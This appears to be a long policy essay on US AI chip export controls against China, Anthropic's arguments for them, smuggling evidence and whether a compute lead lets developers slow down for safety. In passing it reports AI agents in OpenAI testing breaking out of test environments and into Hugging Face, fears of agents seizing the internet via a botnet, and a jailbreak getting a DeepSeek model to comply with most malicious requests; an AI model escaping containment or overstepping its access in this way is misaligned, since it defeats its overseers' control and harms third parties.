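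This shows only that a chip lead keeps its value. Amodei's claim that the value grows also depends on his forecast. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Because efficiency gains let each chip do more, selling or withholding the same number of chips makes a bigger difference as such AI gets closer.

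His figures also give an estimate of how long a chip shortage might hold a country back. A laboratory with 50,000 chips has a twentieth of the compute of one with a million. If its methods become four times as efficient every year, it needs log 20 ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.2 years to match what the larger laboratory can do today. The larger one will have advanced too by then, but both could reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help design a weapon. On these assumptions, the controls delay a capability by about two years but do not prevent it.

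Amodei thought that the delay could decide the balance of power. If China also obtained millions of chips, he wrote, there would be a "bipolar world" in which both the United States and China had what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He didn't expect that balance to last, because China could probably put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, there would be a "unipolar world", at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had such models. They might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

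Both forecasts need more support than he gives them. He offers no evidence in the essay that equally matched AI would favour China's armed forces, and he presents the lasting American lead only as a possibility. The following week he told an interviewer that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and a lead of two years or less is quite different from permanent superiority. He also said that the world would eventually need some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. In a footnote, he wrote that the aim was to prevent military dominance and that China should still share in the medical and economic benefits.

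The LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately if they appear in 2026 or 2027. The same post suggests the best answer, which is that a thief without enough chips could not run the stolen model widely enough to compete. Amodei told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model was not very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one was much harder. He said that keeping the best models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from US counterintelligence and the models themselves. His unipolar world therefore requires secure laboratories as well as scarce chips, but the essay discusses only the chips.

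### Whether the controls forced the efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently, so controls meant to hold back Chinese AI might be speeding it up while costing American companies sales. In October, Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

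Amodei replied that DeepSeek had not been short enough of chips for the controls to be the main reason for its inventiveness. Its reported stock was within a factor of two or three of what its American rivals had. He attributed the inventiveness to "very talented engineers."

He also denied that DeepSeek's stock of chips showed that the controls were useless. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that the stock included three types of chip. He told ChinaTalk that about 10,000 were H100s, which DeepSeek must have obtained by smuggling or through a shell company abroad. The other 40,000 or so were H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and H20s, which it could still sell. He argued that if smuggling were easy, all of DeepSeek's chips would have been H100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules.

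The interview also contains some support for his critics. Nvidia had built the H800 with slower connections between chips to stay under the 2022 limits. Amodei said that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that developers could work around the slower connections in training. Learning to do so took time that a laboratory with H100s could spend on other work. The controls probably shaped part of DeepSeek's engineering, and no one can know what the same people would have built with unlimited H100s.

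That still doesn't show that the controls backfired. Chinese laboratories would have to gain more from the better methods they developed under scarcity than they lost by having fewer chips. American laboratories would also have to be unable to copy those methods, but DeepSeek had described its own in a public paper.

Anthropic's accounts of DeepSeek varied. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei said that DeepSeek had not been much more constrained than its American rivals. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its April filing, used the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work" and said that chip restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much power for similar results. Those numbers came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the chip embargo his main constraint. But in the filing's quotation, Liang was talking about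 computing power, and he attributed part of the fourfold figure to less efficient use of data, which chip controls do not cause. The summary also said that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek had used chips obtained before the controls began, whereas Amodei thought that some of DeepSeek's chips had arrived legally afterwards and that others were smuggled.

The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what it wanted to build next. In that case V3 is weak evidence for either side, because the controls would mainly affect the much larger clusters that came later. If the leaked transcript of May 2026 is genuine, Liang's reported complaint about a shortage of Huawei chips fits Amodei's expectation of a growing gap.

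The dates in Anthropic's best statistical evidence for export controls don't fully support its conclusion. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that American laboratories had increased their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021 and Chinese laboratories only threefold. Over three years, that difference would open a gap of about 4.6 times. Anthropic infers that export controls "seemingly" slowed Chinese laboratories. But the slowdown began in late 2021 and the first broad controls came in October 2022, so the controls can't have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

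A week after the essay, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei in *ChinaTalk* about Nvidia's objection that every chip America declines to sell creates a customer for Huawei. Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he called that period "almost irrelevant" because he expected the decisive years for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. Much of the disagreement depends on this forecast. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years can accept a stronger Huawei in 2038 in exchange for a lead now, while someone who expects it in 2040 sees the United States giving up its market, and its leverage over Chinese AI, too early.

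Schneider also asked Amodei how he could warn about AI races and still favour a policy aimed at winning one. Amodei answered that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe, and that holding back a rival widened the lead without requiring American laboratories to hurry. He admitted the plan might be futile.

### What Anthropic asked the government to do

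Anthropic's requests in 2025 began before DeepSeek became famous. On 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) addressed the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. He and Amodei wrote that AI could "extend American military pre-eminence" and that if the administration failed, another country, most likely China, could overtake the United States economically and militarily.

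Amodei and Pottinger were particularly concerned about shell companies that set up data centres for Chinese users in countries still free to import American chips. They proposed allowing data centres in such countries to get the chips only if the centres met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued about a week later, did much of this.

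They answered the objection that other countries would buy from China instead by saying that Huawei's chips were much worse and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. They cited the head of ASML, who expected the restrictions on chipmaking equipment to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in making advanced chips.

On 6 March Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It made four main requests about chips:

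- Control the H20, which the existing rules did not cover. The H20 is poor at initial training but very good at generating text, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a great deal of it.
- Require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before they host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
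- Lower the number of chips that a buyer in the diffusion rule's middle tier could order without a licence. The rule set it at about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million. Anthropic proposed no new figure and wanted a committee of officials to choose one.
- Give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

The threshold matters because thirty orders of 1,700 chips would slightly exceed DeepSeek's reported stock, and none of those orders would have needed a licence or counted towards a country's allocation.

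Anthropic also asked for export restrictions on some model weights and for AI laboratories and intelligence agencies to work more closely on security. It warned that the theft of one frontier model could seriously damage the whole system of controls.

Export controls were one of six areas in Anthropic's submission, along with government testing of AI models, laboratory security, energy supply, government use of AI and preparation for economic change. Anthropic urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, and said that the law should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, so it was asking Washington to help American companies build faster as well as to slow China down.

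In its comments of 29 April on the diffusion rule, Anthropic repeated most of these requests with some changes. It now proposed that middle-tier countries could earn a larger supply of chips by signing agreements against smuggling, and that the agreements for big data centres should also address remote use of the chips by Chinese customers. In February Amodei had been less worried about rented computing, at least inside the United States, because the provider can cut a customer off at once, though he thought renting at scale would eventually have to stop.

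Anthropic mainly wanted the administration to keep the diffusion rule in force while it considered any changes, since Chinese companies were already stockpiling ahead of the 15 May deadline. It also made an industrial argument that had little to do with China's military. It warned that without the rule, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw data centres overseas, as had happened with solar panel and battery production, and it wanted the AI build-out to happen "in America and by American firms".

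Sales figures in Anthropic's filing help explain why the company cared so much about the H20. Citing Reuters, Anthropic wrote that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion, and that Chinese companies had then ordered 1.3 million more. Amodei had written in January that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. According to the filing's figures, China was already getting them legally, though the chips were a weaker model and spread over many companies.

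Anthropic had only brief success. The company applauded the April halt to H20 exports, but the administration dropped the diffusion rule two weeks after the comments went in and reversed the H20 halt in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* agreed with the plan's language about denying adversaries advanced computing and expressed concern about the H20 reversal. In December Chhabra (2025), who had helped shape the original controls in the Biden White House, told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead.

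### The smuggling claims and their evidence

Anthropic supported its April requests with examples of smuggling. In the two that drew most of the attention, it wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for both video games and AI.

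Both incidents happened, but neither involved AI chips. The first was in 2022, when Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau to Zhuhai who said she was five months pregnant. Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* reports she was carrying 202 Intel desktop processors and nine iPhones.

In April 2023, Hong Kong Customs searched a car bound for mainland China and found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "computer display cards", together worth about 600,000 Hong Kong dollars, or some $77,000 (Hong Kong Customs, 2023). PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identifies the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, which were about ten years old. Cases of ordinary contraband like this one provide almost no evidence about how Chinese laboratories obtain H100s.

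Anthropic's third example is an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. At about $226 each, these were far too cheap to be advanced AI chips like the H100, which cost about $23,500 each by Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700. Anthropic's source, Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, gives the value as $11.6 million. According to Mezha.Media, the chips converted analogue signals to digital ones, and the authorities controlled them because they could help to make weapons of mass destruction. The case shows that China can obtain restricted electronics through an allied country, but it is not evidence of large-scale AI chip smuggling, and the operation began two years before the United States restricted AI chips.

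The rest of the filing's evidence is more relevant. Anthropic cites a report in The Information that several smuggling rings regularly handled deals of more than $100 million. It also cites a $390 million scheme in Singapore to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, though at the time this was an allegation by prosecutors. Nvidia dismissed the smuggling claims, and Anthropic said it "stands by" the filing, according to TechPowerUp.

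Better evidence of smuggling came in December 2025, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the seizure of more than $50 million in advanced GPUs destined for China and other restricted places. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, or about 6,800 chips at the filing's price for an H100. Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal proves how cut-throat the global* reports a much larger accusation, that a Singaporean company smuggled more than $2 billion of Nvidia AI chips to China in 2023 and 2024.

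Enforcement totals can mislead in the same way as the South Korean case. Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling chip technology to China. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, for shipping chipmaking equipment, and another large settlement from Cadence, whose employees had passed chip design technology to a Chinese university.

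Amodei had written in January that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The trade alleged in the Singapore case, if it happened, falls between those amounts and would equal roughly 85,000 chips. That is more than DeepSeek's reported stock, so smuggling could perhaps supply a serious laboratory, but it is less than a tenth of the million chips he most wanted to keep out of China.

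## The argument that a chip lead makes AI safer

In early 2025 Amodei defended chip controls mainly on grounds of national power, and gave a safety reason only when an interviewer asked for one. By 2026 Anthropic was making both cases in the same documents. Supporters of controls use three arguments, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

One argument is that a company far ahead of its rivals has time to test a new model properly and still release it first, while a company with a rival close behind must choose between the two. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an early statement of this view, held that every month of lead would matter for safety, because the greatest danger was a tight race in which both sides abandoned caution. The harm it describes is an accident or a loss of control, in which developers build a system they cannot direct or shut down.

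Another argument is that governments can oversee a few developers more easily than many. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names compute governance, the idea of overseeing AI by controlling chips, as one of two main origins of the current American rules. The argument covers both accidents and misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

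Reducing the number of developers helps only if the remaining ones are careful. The worst known incident of 2026 happened in the United States in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents.

The remaining argument is about power, and it would hold even if AI always stayed under human control. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their spying and policing, and that powerful AI could free them from that need. Anthropic also expects the Chinese military to put new AI abilities into the field within weeks. This danger alone gives no reason to want American companies to slow down.

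*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei combined the arguments. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were preventing, and that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.) Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, sees a contradiction, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. But Amodei presented these as two possible outcomes, so he doesn't have to believe in both at once. Bauschard more usefully asks what the lead is in, since a country can have the best model and still be behind in robots, factories or cyber defence.

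Only the argument about time makes a lead itself a safety measure. It has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Chips decide which developers are at the frontier.
2. Export controls can preserve the chip lead.
3. A chip lead becomes a capability lead, meaning that the leader's best models are months or years ahead.
4. The leader spends that lead on caution.

### Chips and the frontier

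Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says that talent, data and better methods are no use without enough of it. The most persuasive support for this claim comes from Chinese executives. Those at leading laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge." These executives want the chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But they also contradict Chinese officials and state media, who say that the controls are futile.

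According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead.

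Under the scaling laws, what counts is how many times compute doubles. Sixteen is 2⁴, or four doublings, so one doubling of the ratio is worth about

13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.25 months of lead.

This gives a rough estimate of how much chip sales would shorten the lead. If the maximum H200 sales multiplied the leading Chinese laboratories' compute by 3.5, the lowest multiple IAPS projected for China as a whole, the 13-month lead would shrink by 3.25 × log₂ 3.5 ≈ 5.9 months, or nearly half.

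ChinaTalk cites a reply by Anson Ho of Epoch AI to the objection that a chip shortage makes Chinese engineers inventive. Ho sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better methods faster than laboratories with many. Finding better methods requires experiments, which require compute.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as to export controls. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Frontier work requires chips, but some Chinese laboratories could not afford an American-sized cluster even if Washington let them buy one.

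### Keeping the chip lead

Estimates of the US chip lead over China differ because they count different things, but all of them show a large lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of total compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, puts the current ratio at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of ten to one and growing.

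China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. China cannot obtain ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace TSMC's supply, gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer, and those chips perform worse. The project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it predicts will be the crucial years for AI.

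The more immediate threat to the lead is evasion of the controls, which Anthropic calls an open secret. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad addresses this practice but has been in force for only a few weeks.

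Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes a more ambitious belief, common in Washington, that the United States can "lock in" its advantage permanently. The argument about time requires only that the lead last through the few years in which developers first build dangerous systems, and that those years come before China can supply itself with chips.

Anthropic's own confidence is harder to defend. *2028* calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to loopholes and copying. That reasoning would support the controls whatever the size of the gap, since a wide one would show that they work and a narrow one that they need tightening. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.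 The accusation is unfair to the claim about chips, for which several independent counts exist, but it is stronger against the claim that a lead in chips produces a similar lead in models.

### From chips to capabilities

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half across dozens of tests. Anthropic says "at least several months." Epoch dates each model from its public release, which probably understates the lag, because American laboratories often hold back their best models for months and Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to allow for this.

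None of these figures isolates the effect of export controls, because the controls have prevented anyone from observing since 2022 how far behind China would be if it could buy every chip it wanted. Even without controls, lack of money would probably leave Chinese laboratories some way behind. Smuggled and rented chips make the lag smaller than it would be if the controls were perfectly enforced. Distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, also narrows the lag.

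Distillation may explain much of why the measured gap is six or seven months, rather than the 13 that the chip lead should produce. The Institute for Progress estimates that it narrows the gap by about 6.5 months. American companies describe it as large-scale theft, and Anthropic says that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Drafting also includes adopting methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buying training data months later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole narrows the gap by somewhat more than 6.5 months.

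If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so stopping distillation would lengthen the lead by as much as cutting the Chinese laboratories' compute to a quarter. The two policies overlap because, as Anthropic points out, Chinese laboratories need a minimum of compute to distil well. But someone who wants a longer lead for the sake of safety has at least as much reason to care about distillation as about chips. The companies have started to hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round it. Hiding the reasoning also works less well for coding, where the customer sees each action the model takes.

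*2028* sets a target lead of 12 to 24 months. The existing compute ratio of 16 to one should already produce a lead of about 13 months if drafting stopped, so 12 months looks attainable. A 24-month lead would, by the same calculation, take a ratio of about 170 to one. Anthropic would answer that a compute advantage compounds once AI does much of the research, because the laboratory with more chips then also has more researchers. The old relation between compute and capability could therefore underestimate the lead, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

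The lag has not obviously grown while the controls have been in force. In July 2025 CNAS expected the gap to widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. Amodei compared DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 with American models seven to ten months older, and estimates of the lag are about the same nearly two years later. The methods differ, so this is weak evidence. A steady lag could mean that the controls do little, or that they have prevented gains China would otherwise have made.

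Some supporters of controls think the amount of AI a country can run matters more than the gap between models. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, but argued that the United States would keep its advantage because it could run AI on a far larger scale. Parrack similarly argues that, even with equally good models, the United States could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. This is a good argument about power, and the extra capacity might help with defence against AI-driven attacks, but it does little to support the argument about time. If the danger is that a laboratory loses control of its own system, a Chinese laboratory with an equally capable model and a ninth of the compute could still cause it.

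### Whether the leader slows down

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one responsible could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

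He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm that they have. Training would continue. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn much from present models, and he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

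The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and measures against model theft and distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

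According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. By this reasoning, export controls that widen the lead let democracies slow down more. In the autumn, OpenAI made much the same argument in a policy paper on computing campuses. It said that an American chip advantage makes developers better able to pace frontier AI responsibly and gives the United States and its allies more time for safety standards, oversight and international coordination. OpenAI also asked for more American AI infrastructure in the paper, as Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*.

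OpenAI's commitment to this position is recent. In October, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that the company had stopped pushing for chip controls (Stan 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI privately supported tighter controls.

Both companies have slowed down somewhat. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and has paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was unsatisfactory in January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and their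 lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is weaker evidence that a lead produces caution, because OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their test environments more than once. Parrack counts it as a forced pause, and suggests that a steadier pace might lose no time if it prevented such setbacks.

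These decisions don't show that a lead over China made the companies careful. At Davos in January, Amodei said that AI companies could not slow down because adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports. By November Anthropic had delayed its training, although China was still only months behind. Amodei said that the summer's incidents and the speed of progress had changed his mind. That suggests that a company may slow down because it is frightened, even without a longer lead, and that a longer lead alone might not make it slow down.

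Anthropic's formal policy makes having a lead a condition for pausing development. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But that competitor could be American, and export controls on China do not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complains that it must make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

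*2028* says that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety measures, and that a long lead would give democracies room to set rules. It doesn't describe American companies using that room to slow down, a part of the argument that Amodei added four months later. In the paper's hopeful scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If the US were using its lead to be more cautious, the lead would shrink, or at least stop growing.

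Amodei and OpenAI both propose common rules to address competition among American developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. If such rules bound every American developer, the main competitors outside them would be Chinese, and the size of the American lead over China would determine how strict the rules could be. Without such rules, American companies could just as easily use the extra months to release products faster.

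Some critics doubt that the companies should decide how much caution is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed slowing the AI race when his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's best safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supports the three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to attach to the NDAA, the annual defence bill.

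### What an extra year or two would require

A lead of a few months is long enough for a delay of six weeks, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Suppose that Chinese laboratories would reach some critical capability four months after American ones, a cautious reading of Anthropic's "several months." If the Americans delay by 12 months and the Chinese carry on as before, the Chinese get there eight months ahead, or 20 months ahead if the delay is 24 months.

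To avoid this, the lead plus any delay on the Chinese side must be at least as long as the American slowdown:

lead + Chinese delay ≥ American slowdown.

The table shows how much Chinese delay the plan would require with different leads.

| American lead | Delay needed for a 12-month slowdown | Delay needed for a 24-month slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (cautious case) | 8 months | 20 months |
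| 7 months (Epoch's average) | 5 months | 17 months |
| 13 months (Institute for Progress, without distillation) | None | 11 months |
| 24 months (top of Anthropic's target) | None | None |

A one-year slowdown is therefore barely possible without Chinese cooperation, and only if Chinese laboratories lose nearly all the help they get from American models. A two-year slowdown would require either the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for or considerable Chinese restraint. In February 2025, Amodei talked of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, but his newer proposal would take more time than the entire present lead.

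If Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones, an American slowdown could slow them too, which makes the plan look somewhat better. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow, and concludes that the United States could probably slow down for a while and stay ahead. The benefit is clearest when American companies keep training models but delay releasing them. A six-month delay would deprive Chinese laboratories of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The companies would have longer to test each model before release, but the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside their own laboratories, where a loss of control could begin.

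Parrack describes a way to slow research without giving up any lead. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could slow to the Chinese pace and stay the same distance ahead. A capability 12 months away at full speed would then take about 11 months longer, and one six months away would take about five months longer. Since Chinese laboratories have so far stayed close with much less compute, this plan too probably depends on stopping them from using American advances to keep up.

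The rest of the time would have to come from Chinese restraint. Amodei proposes four levels of coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The article compares his plan with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting the follower's chip supply does not end it. Chip controls might still slow the sprint, which is what Amodei wants them to do.

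Each side would also need to check that the other had slowed down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways to do this, with and without the other country's help. Amodei takes as his model the SALT arms control talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

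## What makes a position on China hawkish

Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and also to negotiate limits on AI with Beijing. Critics who call him a hawk are thinking of the chips, and people who defend him can point to the negotiations. They talk past each other because "hawkish" covers several attitudes towards a rival state, and a person can hold one without the others. Four of them matter here:

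1. Denial: wanting to keep a capability from the rival.
2. Lasting superiority: wanting to stay ahead indefinitely, rather than for a limited time and purpose.
3. Enmity by nature: regarding the rival as an enemy because of what it is, so that nothing it does could change that.
4. Rejecting negotiation: ruling out agreements with the rival, or accepting only its surrender.

Anyone who supports chip controls on China meets the test of denial, because the controls deny China chips. Their support doesn't settle the other three questions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and in the same years the United States signed the SALT agreements with the Soviet Union.

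In a March 2021 statement to the Senate, Saif Khan, the CSET researcher who later worked on the 2022 controls in the White House, called for tight controls on technology exports to human rights abusers, among whom he counted China. In the same statement, he urged senators to look for ways to collaborate with competitors, "including China", to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends a similar combination to the Trump administration. Under its "dual-track" strategy, Washington would prioritize competition, accept that China will develop advanced AI anyway, and use the president's preference for bilateral deals to reduce the risks both countries face.

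Controls might still make such deals harder to reach, but someone can misjudge a policy's effect without being hostile to the other side.

### Aschenbrenner and the race to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to meeting all four tests. A course page at Aalborg University calls the view of China in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, "among the most hawkish mainstream perspectives on AI governance".

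Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give whoever has it complete military dominance. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks automated scientists working day and night could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them. He concludes that "the United States must win".

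Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow its progress. If science sped up too little to undermine nuclear deterrence, coming second would be dangerous but would not mean being conquered.

He puts less weight on chip controls than Anthropic does. In 2024 he thought that the kind of chips China could already make, comparable in manufacturing technology to Nvidia's A100, would be good enough. He expected electricity and construction to be the main limit on the largest training clusters, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He most wanted to deny China the secrets of American laboratories, whose security he thought so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal their methods and model weights. He did call the number of chips China could make a critical open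 question. Huawei's output is still very small beside Nvidia's, which on that point supports the people who put more weight on chips.

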